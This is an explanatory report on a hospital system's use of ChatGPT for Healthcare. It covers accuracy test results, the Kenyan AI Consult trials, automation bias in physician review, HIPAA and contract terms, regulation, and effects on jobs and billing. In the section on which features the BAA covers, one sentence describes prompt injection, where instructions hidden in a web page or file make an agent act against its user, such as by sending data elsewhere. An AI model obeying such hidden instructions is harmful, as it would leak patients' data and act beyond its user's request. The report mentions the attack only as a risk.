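The combined figure could also hide poor performance on one use. The 27 uses averaged about 162 ratings each, so if all 39 failures belonged to one use, about a quarter of its ratings would have been unfavorable. That is an extreme assumption, but a hospital that wanted the product for one task would need the breakdown, which OpenAI did not publish.

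Multiplying 0.9% by a hospital's caseload doesn't give a sound estimate of its unsafe drafts. At a thousand reviews a week, the number in Purinton's hypothetical example, the result would be nine a week, or about 470 a year. But the 0.9% is a share of ratings, not cases. Several physicians may have rated the same response, and a doctor may ask several questions about one patient. AdventHealth's cases could also be harder or easier than OpenAI's. Its staff were using an older model in May, and nobody has explained how the chart text reached it. The estimate also wouldn't show how many drafts did harm, since an unsafe draft does none if the doctor corrects it.

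The true number could be well above or well below nine. Chance accounts for only a small part of that uncertainty. With 39 failures in 4,363 independent ratings, the underlying rate would probably be between 0.65% and 1.2%.

The November test covered agents that operate the health record by clicking and typing. Physicians designed the tasks, which simulated messages in a clinician's inbox. Pennic reports that OpenAI ran its models at maximum reasoning effort. A hospital that chose a cheaper or faster setting might get worse results. About three failures in 325 tasks are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 0.3% to 2.7%.

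Physicians also gave 646 assessments of how helpful GPT-6 Astra had been, or about two per task. They chose "very helpful" or "extremely helpful" in 93% of them, and the other 45 or so were less favorable. A response's helpfulness can differ from its safety, since an agent that stops at the first screen is safe but useless, and a draft with one wrong date may still save the doctor a lot of typing.

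Other products have had much worse results. *Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps* (Diaz, 2026) describes a study in *Nature* that found safety gaps in 17% of the summaries from a Google health agent. That agent did personal health tasks instead of summarizing hospital charts for doctors, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI's product is safer. The difference could come from the software, the cases or how strict the reviewers were.

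### The first Penda Health study

All these tests examined the model's output, not what happened to patients. As evidence from real care, OpenAI's January launch page cited a study of Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship.

Penda's tool, AI Consult, works in the background of the health record. When a clinical officer finishes a section, such as the diagnosis, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It then shows a green mark for no concerns, a yellow bell for advice the clinician can choose to open, or a red pop-up for a serious problem. The clinician must acknowledge a red pop-up but doesn't have to follow its advice.

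*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 15 clinics from January 30 to April 18, 2025. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians at each clinic access to the tool. In the end, 57 clinicians had it and 49 did not. The paper reports 39,849 visits in total, but its two groups add up to 39,579.

A group of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI. After a month to get used to the tool, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis, 13% fewer in treatment, 32% fewer in taking patients' histories and 10% fewer in choosing tests than those without it.

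AI Consult prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14, but most errors remained. Based on those rates, the physician raters must have found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Their standard was strict, covering follow-up instructions and patient education as well as drugs.

OpenAI paid for the study, employed several of its authors and selected the raters, who often disagreed. When two physicians assessed the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. This makes the error rates less reliable, but it doesn't undermine the main result, because random disagreement among raters who don't know which group a visit is in is more likely to obscure a real difference than to create one. In HealthBench's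 grading, according to The Decoder, GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agree with one another. Given how much the physicians in this study disagreed, that may be a fairly low standard.

A more serious limitation is that the raters saw only the notes. If a pop-up reminds a clinical officer to write down something they had already checked, the notes improve without any change in care. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

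### The later randomized trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports another test of AI Consult at 16 Penda clinics, this time with patients' health as the main outcome. NIHR Birmingham BRC announced the results on June 26 in *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), more than five months after OpenAI cited the earlier study. Some Penda staff were again among the authors, but the Gates Foundation funded the trial.

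In the trial, 103 clinical officers treated 9,691 patients. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 102 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 in the comparison group (2.0%). After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult. But the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial didn't establish any benefit to patients.

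NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* described the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The decrease appears only after adjustment. The unadjusted rate was slightly higher in the AI group, though a reader could easily take NPR's description to mean that fewer patients in that group had failed treatment.

Failures were so rare that the trial had little chance of detecting a modest effect. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that detecting one would take about 139,000 people. The improvement in clinicians' work was clearer. Reviewers examined 2,000 visits, and the odds of their judging the diagnosis or the treatment plan appropriate were about 1.7 times as high with AI Consult as without it. Antibiotic prescribing did not differ detectably, and the median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups.

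NPR also describes a visit in which the tool helped find a heart defect. A clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought a 4-month-old boy with a fever had a cold. The tool displayed a yellow box with advice to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the defect. Njeri finds the advice useful about half the time and seldom wrong.

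### Good advice that clinicians did not take

OpenAI's main assurance about AdventHealth is that a doctor makes the final decision. The Kenyan trial provides unusually direct evidence of how well such a safeguard works, because an expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged both the advice and the clinician's response.

The panel considered 918 of the 1,000 alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, 42 (4.2%) at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and was neutral about the other 40. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged the clinicians' response unjustified in 716 cases (71.6%).

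At least 674 of the unjustified responses involved advice that the panel did not consider unsafe or inappropriate, even assuming that clinicians responded badly to all 42 poor alerts. The main failure was therefore that clinicians didn't make proper use of reasonable advice, which happened much more often than following faulty advice.

Part of the reason is timing. While testing the tool, Penda found that warnings often arrived after clinicians had explained the next steps to the patient, and taking back that advice was awkward. Some clinicians wrote their notes only after the patient had gone to collect medicine. In the first month of the earlier study, clinicians who could see the red alerts left about as many problems unresolved as those who couldn't.

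Penda then appointed experienced users at each clinic to coach their colleagues and told clinicians how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved alert fell from 35–40% to 20%, but stayed at about 40% in the other group. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4%, which could have been chance, to 13%.

OpenAI concluded from the first study that model performance was "no longer the limiting factor". The later trial partly supports this, since a lot of good advice went unused. It also suggests that AdventHealth's count of messages per user is the wrong measure of safety. Penda tracked whether clinicians resolved the problem after a warning, which a message count can't show.

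We can't use Penda's results in Kenya to estimate how often AdventHealth's physician advisors approve a bad draft, because the two workflows are almost reversed. At Penda, the model checks a clinician's decision, and the easy mistake is to dismiss its warning. AdventHealth's advisors check a draft written by the model, which makes them prone to automation bias, or accepting the draft when they shouldn't.

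In the first study, physicians found treatment errors in 34% of visits where the model's final mark for treatment was green, compared with 68% where it was red. The colors were informative, but green did not reliably mean that the treatment was free of errors.

To test properly for automation bias, AdventHealth could plant errors in some drafts and compare its physician advisors' decisions with those of colleagues who had only the chart. Using old cases would pose no risk to patients, and the results would show which kinds of error the advisors catch.

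### Why omissions are harder to catch

Omissions are harder for a doctor to catch than false statements. The doctor can check a stated detail, such as the time of a drug's first dose, but has no reason to search for a note they don't know exists when the draft reads well and every citation in it is correct.

A reviewer can reliably find omissions only by reading the chart, which is the work the summary is supposed to replace. A physician advisor who spends two minutes on a case can check several statements but can't read dozens of notes. As AdventHealth saves more time on reading, it depends more on what the model includes.

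This also makes errors hard to count. Suppose that of 1,000 drafts, 20 contain a false statement that matters and another 20 leave out something important. If advisors catch 16 of the false statements but only four of the omissions, the finished reviews still contain four false statements and 16 omissions. A manager who counted the advisors' corrections would find 16 false statements and four omissions, and conclude that omissions were rare.

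Having the model answer a fixed set of questions for every case could help. These might cover when treatment began, how long the admitting doctor expected the patient to stay, and whether any note disagreed. An answer of "No expected stay recorded" would show the reviewing doctor a gap that would be easy to miss in a paragraph of prose. The model could still wrongly answer that no note disagreed, but the doctor would at least know what to look for.

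### Doctors without AI make mistakes too

ChatGPT should be judged against AdventHealth's alternative, a doctor reading the same long chart alone, rather than against a perfect reviewer. Doctors working alone also miss things. Staff in the Duke trial did somewhat less complete work without the chart-review software, and the model in the nursing home study found mistakes by the human reviewers. Penda's clinicians also had plenty of room to improve before they saw any alerts.

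Doctors may also get worse at this work late in the day, while the software does not tire. If AI Consult mainly made up for fatigue in the Kenyan trial, it might have helped more at night than during the day. Agweyu and colleagues found no evidence that its effect varied with the time of the visit, but they had too few treatment failures to rule that out.

These are good reasons to combine a doctor with a model, but how much the combination helps depends on whether the two make their mistakes independently. If each would miss an important fact in 5% of cases and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss it in only 0.25%. But if the doctor reads only the model's summary, the doctor misses whatever the model missed, and the rate stays at 5%. Real reviews probably fall in between.

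An advisor can check the model's recommendation more independently by reading a few key chart entries and forming a tentative view before opening the draft, rather than starting with the draft. This would add perhaps a minute or two per case, which is a large share of the eight minutes in Purinton's example but probably worth it when the decision is close.

### What AdventHealth has published on quality

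The May account mentions quality only as an aim. Purinton spoke of making a 10-minute review much shorter "while maintaining quality", and OpenAI wrote that the goal in utilization management was to shorten reviews while keeping quality and consistency. The account has no error rate, no comparison with earlier reviews and no figure for how often advisors change the model's draft.

Teams reported fewer rounds of rework because first drafts had become more consistent, which is the closest thing to a result. This is mildly encouraging, but consistent drafts can still be wrong. For example, a model that always takes the time of the admission order as the start of care will make the same mistake in every case where treatment began earlier.

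A figure for how often advisors edit the drafts would also be hard to interpret. If they accept 95% without changes, the drafts may be excellent, or the advisors may have stopped reading closely.

AdventHealth could find out by having a second doctor review a random sample of cases from the full chart, without seeing the draft or the first decision. At a thousand reviews a week, checking one in 20 would take about eight hours a week if each took 10 minutes, or 6% of the 133 hours in Purinton's example. The checks would have to continue for some time, because even if the second doctor found no serious errors in the 200 cases checked in the first four weeks, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or 15 wrong decisions a week.

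## What protects patients' data, and which rules apply?

HIPAA, the main US law on health privacy, and a contract it requires between the hospital and OpenAI both cover patient information in ChatGPT for Healthcare. Both leave much of the work of protecting that information to the hospital, which decides what staff may enter, which features to turn on and how long to keep conversations. Rules specific to AI affect clinical advice more than payment reviews or office work.

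### What HIPAA requires of a hospital

HIPAA's Privacy Rule applies to hospitals, insurers and their suppliers. It covers information that identifies a person and concerns their health, care or payment for care. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The HIPAA Privacy Rule*, a hospital can use this information without the patient's permission for treatment, payment and routine operations. A physician advisor's case review is payment work, so HIPAA does not require AdventHealth to ask patients before using ChatGPT for it.

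A supplier that handles identifiable information on a hospital's behalf is a "business associate" and needs a business associate agreement (BAA). HHS, the federal health department, gives the example of a consultant who performs utilization reviews for a hospital. OpenAI is in a similar position when its software summarizes charts for such reviews.

HIPAA does not cover information that can no longer identify anyone. To meet that standard, a hospital can get an expert to confirm that the risk of identification is very small, or it can remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names and most dates. Using the second method for a two-midnight review, someone would have to replace the admission date with something like "day 1" throughout the chart.

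Hospitals must also limit many uses of patient information to the minimum necessary. This rule applies to payment reviews, but not when one doctor sends information to another for treatment. An advisor may need every note from the current stay, but probably not a psychiatric history from 10 years ago. A connection that loads the whole record makes the advisor's work easier, but it also makes it harder for the hospital to follow this rule.

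A separate Security Rule covers electronic information. Regulators have proposed stricter requirements for encryption and multi-factor sign-in, but final action is projected for July 2027 (McDermott, *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*). The Privacy Rule changed sooner. In November, Hughes (2026) reported in *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps* that a final rule will give patients their records faster.

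### What the contract binds OpenAI to do

AdventHealth's BAA is not public. The HIPAA Journal's *Is ChatGPT for Healthcare HIPAA Compliant?* reports that OpenAI draws up these agreements case by case and lets customers preview them only under a nondisclosure agreement. The best public guide is a template from November 2024, more than a year before ChatGPT for Healthcare launched. In it, OpenAI agrees to:

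- use and disclose patient information only as the contract or the law allows
- protect it with appropriate safeguards and hold subcontractors to the same restrictions
- report security incidents and improper disclosures promptly
- open its relevant records to federal investigators
- certify, if the customer asks after the contract ends, that it has returned or destroyed the information

The template also requires the hospital to train its staff and test the software's accuracy for the hospital's own uses, including billing. If AdventHealth's contract has the same testing requirement, AdventHealth should already have unpublished accuracy results for case review.

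Another clause bars the customer from presenting the model's output as human-generated. This could matter when a hospital sends an insurer a rationale that ChatGPT drafted. The template doesn't specify how much a doctor must rewrite before the text counts as the doctor's own.

The template limits OpenAI's liability to the greater of $1 million or three times the customer's payments over the previous year. For a hospital system that pays $2 million a year, the limit would be $6 million. If a breach exposed 500,000 patients, that would be $12 per patient, and the hospital system would have to cover any further costs itself or through insurance.

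No contract or feature can make a hospital compliant. HHS's *What You Should Know About OCR HIPAA Privacy Rule Guidance Materials* explains that the department does not certify any product as "HIPAA compliant". A hospital could sign a BAA, buy every security option and still break the law by giving the whole finance department access to patients' charts. That is why OpenAI describes its product as supporting compliance.

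### What each control does

OpenAI offers five main controls, each of which leaves some risk:

| Control | Risk it reduces | Risk it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| No training on customer content | A later model learns and repeats patient details | OpenAI still stores conversations |
| Single sign-on and roles | Former staff keep access, or staff get functions they don't need | An authorized employee enters a chart without a good reason |
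| Audit logs | Misuse leaves no trace | Nobody reads the logs, or someone reads them too late |
| Customer-managed encryption keys | A thief can read stolen stored data | Data is readable while the software is using it |
| Data residency | Stored conversations leave the chosen country | Some processing and connected services may be elsewhere |

The first control matters because removing something a model has learned is much harder than deleting a file. OpenAI states that it does not train on content from ChatGPT for Healthcare. For managed workplace accounts in general, however, an administrator may be able to opt in to sharing data to improve OpenAI's models, according to the company's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account*. A hospital should make sure that nobody can do this with patient information.

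With customer-managed keys, OpenAI encrypts stored conversations with its own data keys, and the hospital's key service encrypts those data keys with a master key that OpenAI never sees. To read a conversation, OpenAI has to ask the hospital's service to decrypt the data key. If the hospital withdraws permission, OpenAI typically loses access within an hour, according to OpenAI's *EKM Technical FAQ*.

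This gives a hospital a drastic way to cut off access in an emergency. Permanently losing the master key makes every stored conversation unreadable, including any the hospital needs for an investigation. The keys can't hide a chart from OpenAI's systems during normal use, because the model can only summarize readable text.

Eligible ChatGPT for Healthcare customers can keep their stored content and the model's main computation in the US, according to a January 2026 update to OpenAI's *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025). But other steps, such as extracting text from an uploaded PDF, may still happen abroad, according to OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*. A 2023 Florida law requires many health care providers to keep any patient information they store offsite within the continental US, its territories or Canada. The law concerns storage, so it is less clear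 whether it covers brief processing elsewhere.

The hospital also has to secure its own devices. OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026) for ChatGPT Enterprise warns that the app or a browser may store unfinished messages on the device. An unencrypted laptop could expose part of a chart even if OpenAI's systems are secure.

### How long OpenAI keeps conversations

OpenAI says on its training site that chats normally stay in a user's account until the user deletes them. Owners of an Enterprise workspace can set a shorter period of at least 90 days. OpenAI promises that ChatGPT for Healthcare customers also control retention, but it is unclear whether the same minimum applies.

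According to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, OpenAI removes deleted conversations within 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them longer. On May 28, OpenAI added a second exception for data it reasonably needs to protect its services or other people from harm.

With a 90-day retention setting and 30 days for deletion, the text of a chart could stay on OpenAI's systems for about four months after a review. At a thousand reviews a week, OpenAI would hold text from about 17,000 reviews at any one time. A shorter retention period limits what a breach can expose but leaves less evidence for someone checking how a decision went wrong. AdventHealth could export the records it needs for audits and delete the rest.

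The May changes also added a statement that workplace administrators can view, export and delete employees' conversations. Under the earlier wording, only users could view their own conversations. Administrators' access helps a hospital investigate misuse, but it also lets more people read patients' details.

### Which features the BAA covers

Patient information is not safe to enter in every part of the product. OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* lists chat, medical search, plugins, ChatGPT Work and Codex among the features the BAA covers. These features are not covered and are off by default:

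- improved memory, which draws on a user's past chats
- web browsing by ChatGPT Work when it runs in the cloud
- scheduled tasks that start when something happens in a connected app
- internet access for code that ChatGPT runs in a chat

Administrators can turn these features on, but staff must not use them with patient information. With improved memory, for example, an advisor who reviews 20 patients a day could find a detail from one patient's chart in another's draft, which would be both a privacy problem and a medical error.

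In OpenAI's main example for its new agents, the software enters an MRI request on an insurer's website. According to the list, the BAA covers an agent operating a Windows computer but not ChatGPT Work browsing from the cloud, so coverage of this task depends on how the hospital runs the agent. The BAA also does not automatically extend to other companies' services that a plugin connects to.

The BAA's coverage can also change within months. In January, OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Healthcare and ChatGPT Regulated Workspace Features* (2026) listed Codex as unsuitable for patient information, but by November the BAA covered it. The January document warned of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file to make an agent do something its user didn't request, such as sending data elsewhere. Adding a feature to the BAA gives OpenAI legal duties but doesn't rule out such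 an attack.

### Compared with a personal chatbot account

ChatGPT for Healthcare looks much better than what some staff might do without it, such as entering patient information into unapproved chatbots. There is no public evidence that the AdventHealth employees who tried chatbots before the rollout did this.

If an advisor pastes a chart into a personal ChatGPT account, the hospital has no BAA for that account and no log of what the advisor entered. The hospital can't delete the conversation, and the advisor keeps it after leaving the job. Whether OpenAI may train on the text depends on the advisor's own settings. The paid Plus and Pro plans aren't eligible for a BAA either.

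ChatGPT for Clinicians is an individual account and is unsuitable for hospital work, though a doctor might assume otherwise because it can come with a BAA. AdventHealth is responsible for its patients' records, and an agreement between OpenAI and one of its doctors would not give AdventHealth control over them.

An approved tool reduces the temptation to use a personal account only for people who have access to the tool and find it useful. If AdventHealth gave accounts to doctors but not to the case managers who prepare their files, the case managers would have as much reason as before to use their own.

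### When decision-support software is a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device, and the developer may need FDA clearance before selling it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes software for administrative support, including billing and admissions, from this regulation. Drafting a payment rationale probably falls within that exclusion, and drafting a finance report isn't a medical use.

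Software that advises clinicians is excluded only if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyze medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's history or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendation, so they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

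Medical search could meet all four conditions when a neurologist asks about a patient's decline after a stroke, partly because the neurologist can open the cited studies. If the neurologist uploads a brain scan and asks for a diagnosis, the first condition is a problem. The fourth is hard to meet when the question is urgent, because a doctor with two minutes to act can't realistically read the evidence. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its interpretation somewhat, including for software that offers a single recommendation when only one is medically appropriate.

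In its BAA template, OpenAI states that its services are not intended for use as a medical device. This disclaimer may show OpenAI's intent, but it doesn't settle whether the services are a medical device if the company promotes a use that doesn't meet the conditions.

### Rules on discrimination, disclosure and coverage

A federal rule under the Affordable Care Act bars hospitals from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools". Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use factors such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. This is hard to do for a language model, because a chart usually contains several of those factors and nobody can simply list how much weight the model gives each one. A hospital could instead test the model on charts that are identical except for, say,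 the patient's race.

The rule applies to clinical decisions, and HHS wrote when issuing it that ordinary billing tools fall outside it. Case review is harder to classify because it is a billing matter that also involves medical judgment and can affect the patient's later coverage. AdventHealth would be wise to treat case review as subject to the rule.

State rules vary among AdventHealth's nine states. Texas has several from 2025:

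- Practitioners who use AI for diagnosis must review what it produces and tell patients they are using it.
- Patients must receive a disclosure when AI is part of their care or treatment, with more time allowed in emergencies.
- Companies that review care for insurers may not use automated systems to decide, even partly, that care is medically unnecessary.

The disclosure duties could apply to medical search, but probably not to a payment review after the patient's treatment has been decided. The third law and 2024 CMS guidance mainly affect the insurer's side of a dispute. The guidance lets Medicare Advantage plans use algorithms but requires them to base coverage decisions on the individual patient's circumstances.

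Illinois restricts therapists' use of AI, allowing it to help with administrative work but not to make therapeutic decisions. In 2024, Colorado passed a much broader law on AI in important decisions, including health care decisions, but lawmakers later postponed and reconsidered it. Hospitals there have to check which version applies.

| Rules | Case review | Office work | Clinical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
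| HIPAA | Yes | Only with patient information | Yes, if the patient is identifiable |
| FDA device rules | Probably not | No | Depends on the four conditions |
| Federal discrimination rule | Arguably | Generally not | Yes |
| Texas disclosure laws | Probably not | No | Often |
| Limits on AI in coverage decisions | Mainly bind the insurer | No | No |

### AdventHealth's governance

Much of the responsibility therefore falls on AdventHealth's own review process, which includes an executive committee that meets quarterly and a technical group that meets weekly. Purinton cited OpenAI's "governance controls" as one reason for choosing the company. He told OpenAI that AdventHealth wanted "enterprise infrastructure" instead of a demo.

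The group's risk ratings suit this product only if each use has its own rating, because staff can summarize meeting notes and ask for a diagnosis in the same window. AdventHealth has not said whether it rated the uses separately.

ChatGPT for Healthcare's features and terms changed several times in 2026, so one approval also isn't enough. HIPAA already requires hospitals to evaluate their security periodically, as HHS's *Are we required to certify our organization's compliance with the standards?* explains. AdventHealth's technical group can order monthly reviews, which seems about right for the features that handle charts.

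To audit a case review properly, AdventHealth would need the chart text the model received, the advisor's instructions, the draft, the final decision and the name of the person who made it. An access log would show when an advisor used ChatGPT, but not whether the draft left out an important note.

Outside certification for hospital AI is new. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance on responsible use and announced plans for a voluntary certification. AdventHealth helped found the coalition, but OpenAI doesn't mention any certification in its accounts of the rollout. A separate federal program certifies health records software, not how hospitals use AI. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reported in October that regulators had eased that program's requirements,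 though by less than they had proposed.

### Objections to the arrangement

A privacy advocate could object that patients have almost no say, since the hospital doesn't have to ask them first. Patients can request a list of certain disclosures of their data, but it omits those made for treatment, payment and operations, so it wouldn't show the use of ChatGPT.

People who defend sharing patient data without consent usually argue that hospitals couldn't function if they needed consent for every supplier, and that an AI company under a BAA is no different from a billing company. OpenAI adds that patient information remains under the organization's control. That is a good answer to the worry that OpenAI will use charts as it likes, but it doesn't give patients control. AdventHealth could go further than HIPAA requires by telling patients plainly which AI companies receive their information and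 why.

A second objection is that outsiders have to take OpenAI's word for much of this. A hospital can check its own settings, but it can't inspect OpenAI's training data to confirm that it contains no patient charts. OpenAI points to a SOC 2 audit, an outside review of its security controls. The audit is a meaningful safeguard, but it doesn't necessarily examine what went into a model. The contract and the threat of federal penalties also give OpenAI strong reasons to keep its promise.

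A court can also require a company to keep conversations it promised to delete. In 2025, the court in The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve consumer chats that users had deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, which supports its argument that business customers get better protection. But OpenAI's terms allow longer retention when the law requires it, and a future order could be broader.

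Removing identifiers before staff enter a chart into ChatGPT would reduce all these risks but not eliminate them. The Congressional Research Service notes concerns that HIPAA's list of identifiers is outdated and that people could sometimes be identified even after those identifiers are removed. For example, a rare disease, an unusual injury and the name of a small-town employer might together be enough to identify a patient.

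## Who benefits from the time saved?

AdventHealth has not published what its staff do with the time they save. OpenAI's May account describes one doctor who stopped finishing notes in the evening, and teams that say they can do more work without extra staff. AdventHealth may also earn more, because a doctor with more time can contest more of an insurer's decisions. Insurers are also automating their side of these disputes, so some of the saved time could go into longer disputes.

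### What AdventHealth could do with the hours

Purinton gave the example of a 10-minute task cut to two minutes, which would free about 133 hours a week, and then said, "The question is how you reinvest that capacity." OpenAI published no breakdown of how AdventHealth has used the time saved.

| Use of the time | Who gains most directly | Support in the May account |
|---|---|---|
| Longer visits | Patients | An aim, with no figures |
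| More patients | People waiting for care, and the hospital's income | A claim of faster access, with no figures |
| Shorter days | Staff | One physician's evenings |
| Fewer hires | The hospital's budget | Teams report "increased capacity without additional staffing" |

Longer visits and shorter days may be good for everyone involved, but they bring in little money. Thom Bales of the consultancy PwC said in Healthcare Dive's *Artificial intelligence* that AI clearly helps with productivity but that its effect on hospitals' bottom line is still in question. The same article describes federal Medicaid cuts that will leave hospitals with more uninsured patients. A health system with tight margins therefore has a strong reason to use the saved hours to see more patients or hire fewer people, whatever its leaders would prefer.

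The time saved on case reviews is also hard to turn into time with patients. Physician advisors review cases at a desk, so shorter reviews lead to longer visits only if the advisor also treats patients or AdventHealth moves some of the job's hours to a clinic. The promise of more time with patients applies much better to doctors who write their own notes.

OpenAI claims "a measurable improvement in the patient experience" but gives no measurement, such as a survey score or a waiting time. AdventHealth's website mentions a 60% rise in primary care appointments over three years, but it doesn't link the rise to AI, and much of that period presumably came before the rollout. In the largest study of ambient scribes, clinicians saw only about one extra patient every two weeks.

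AdventHealth could use the extra capacity to avoid hiring, without laying anyone off. Suppose its advisors save 38% of their review time, as staff did in the Duke trial, and spend all of it on more reviews. The same doctors could then handle about 60% more cases. If the number of cases grew by 10% a year, AdventHealth could go almost five years without hiring another advisor, and several doctors it would otherwise have hired would not get those jobs.

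### Jobs and workload

AdventHealth says AI should relieve its staff. "AI adoption should not be about replacing people with technology," Purinton told Tuparov, and OpenAI makes the same point about roles in its account. Neither is a promise to keep jobs or to leave workloads unchanged. The public accounts of the rollout mention no job cuts.

The most relevant case elsewhere is at Montefiore, a Bronx hospital, because it involved jobs in utilization management. The Rupture Brief's *Montefiore Nurses File a Second Grievance Over Jobs Sent to Datavant* (2026) reports that 12 registered nurses lost utilization review jobs in July, after the hospital gave their work to the contractor Datavant. They had returned in February from a 41-day strike that won protections against AI. Their contract requires Montefiore to meet with the union if AI reduces staffing or undermines patient care, and the union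 complains that the hospital sent layoff notices before meeting with it.

*National Day of Action set for Sept. 4 to protest AI takeover* (2026) quotes Shaiju Kalathil, a Montefiore nurse and union officer, as saying that "these dedicated nurses are being replaced by AI". Montefiore called the software a "nonclinical program that helps facilitate the paperwork process". Its executives say they don't know exactly which technology Datavant uses, so the AI clause may not apply.

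It is hard to tell how much of the work went to software and how much to Datavant's staff. The nurses suspect that Montefiore's managers now do some of it, which would mean the contractor hasn't fully replaced the nurses. But the hospital's defense supports one of the nurses' worries, because a hospital that doesn't know what tool its contractor uses can't check whether it is accurate.

Nurses' organizations also object to where the money goes. Montefiore nurses say hospitals that sign such AI contracts are putting profits ahead of patients (Hughes, 2026, *Bronx Hospital Laid Off 12 Nurses to Replace Them With Outsourced AI*). In Massachusetts, Mass General Brigham nurses rallied outside an AI forum in September to demand investment in staff (Kuchno, 2026, *MGB nurses rally outside AI forum ahead of strike vote*). Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital bargained over the technology directly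 and won AI guardrails in a new contract, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026).

If AdventHealth cut jobs, physician advisors would probably not be the first to lose theirs, since hospitals still need doctors to make difficult decisions. The nurses and case managers who do the first check are at greater risk. So are people whose whole job is a task the software performs, like the human virtual scribes whom ambient scribe software largely replaced at the University of Wisconsin.

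Staff who keep their jobs could still find them harder. In Purinton's example, an advisor who does 24 reviews a day would have to do 120 to use all the capacity. Each would require a medical judgment, with no easy reading in between and little time to look again at a chart that needs it. If AdventHealth sets caseloads by assuming that reviews take two minutes, it will also discourage the checking that accurate decisions depend on.

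### How faster reviews can win more payment

A hospital with too few advisor hours has to choose which doubtful cases and denials to pursue. If contesting a denial takes a doctor an hour, the hospital will leave many small ones uncontested. When software can assemble the evidence and draft the argument in minutes, more of them become worth contesting.

The gains from appealing more denials could be large. Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) reports that only 12% of prior authorization denials in Medicare Advantage are appealed, but 82% of those appeals succeed. Out of 1,000 denials, that is 120 appeals and about 98 reversals. Appeals of the rest would succeed less often, because people presumably appeal their strongest cases first. But if providers appealed half of the denials and won only half of those appeals, reversals would rise to 250.

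Some of those reversals would help patients get care they need. A well-supported inpatient admission can also protect a Medicare patient's nursing facility coverage. AdventHealth has not published its denial rate, its success on appeal or its share of inpatient admissions before and after the rollout, so outsiders can't tell whether its advisors are winning more payment. Better reviews could also lower its income by catching admissions that don't qualify.

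Insurers were using AI before AdventHealth started using ChatGPT for Healthcare. In *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) cite a 2024 survey of large health insurers in which 37% used AI for prior authorization and 44% for deciding claims. They think approving clear cases quickly is a good use of AI, since it would leave medical reviewers more time for difficult ones.

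Many insurers must have a medical professional review each denial. Mello and colleagues worry mainly that an AI summary can suggest the "right" answer before the reviewer has looked at the file, and AdventHealth's own workflow raises a similar concern. They want insurers to attest that a professional assesses complex requests without an AI-curated summary and a recommendation to deny.

They also describe how appeals software could make insurers' behavior worse. A tool that predicts which appeals will succeed learns from an insurer's past decisions. If it steers hospitals away from appealing to insurers that rarely reverse their decisions, those insurers have a reason to keep denying.

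### Are hospitals' bills rising because of AI?

The evidence on payments is stronger for coding than for admission reviews. Coding turns a patient's chart into the diagnoses and procedures on a bill. A recorded complication can move an inpatient stay into a higher-paying tier, so software that finds more complications in the chart can raise the bill without any change in care.

*Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes Blue Cross insurers' claims from April 2022 to March 2025. Inpatient costs per member rose about 9% from 2023 to 2024. The paper attributes about a fifth of that rise, or 1.8 percentage points, to more complex coding without a matching increase in care.

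The clearest example is anemia after childbirth. At the hospitals where this diagnosis grew fastest, the share of maternity admissions with the diagnosis rose from 4.0% to 12.3%, while the share with a blood transfusion rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. One insurer then audited maternity cases at a hospital system with unusually fast growth and found that fewer than 20% met the clinical criteria for the diagnosis.

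Shawn Stack of HFMA objects that the study mistakes better documentation for aggressive coding. His objection has some merit. The fast-growing hospitals began well below the 7.9% recorded elsewhere, so they may have been missing real cases, and milder anemia often doesn't need a transfusion. But they ended well above the other hospitals, which had reached only 8.2%, so catching up can't explain the whole increase. The audit's findings are even harder to explain as better documentation, though it covered one system that the insurer had picked as an outlier.

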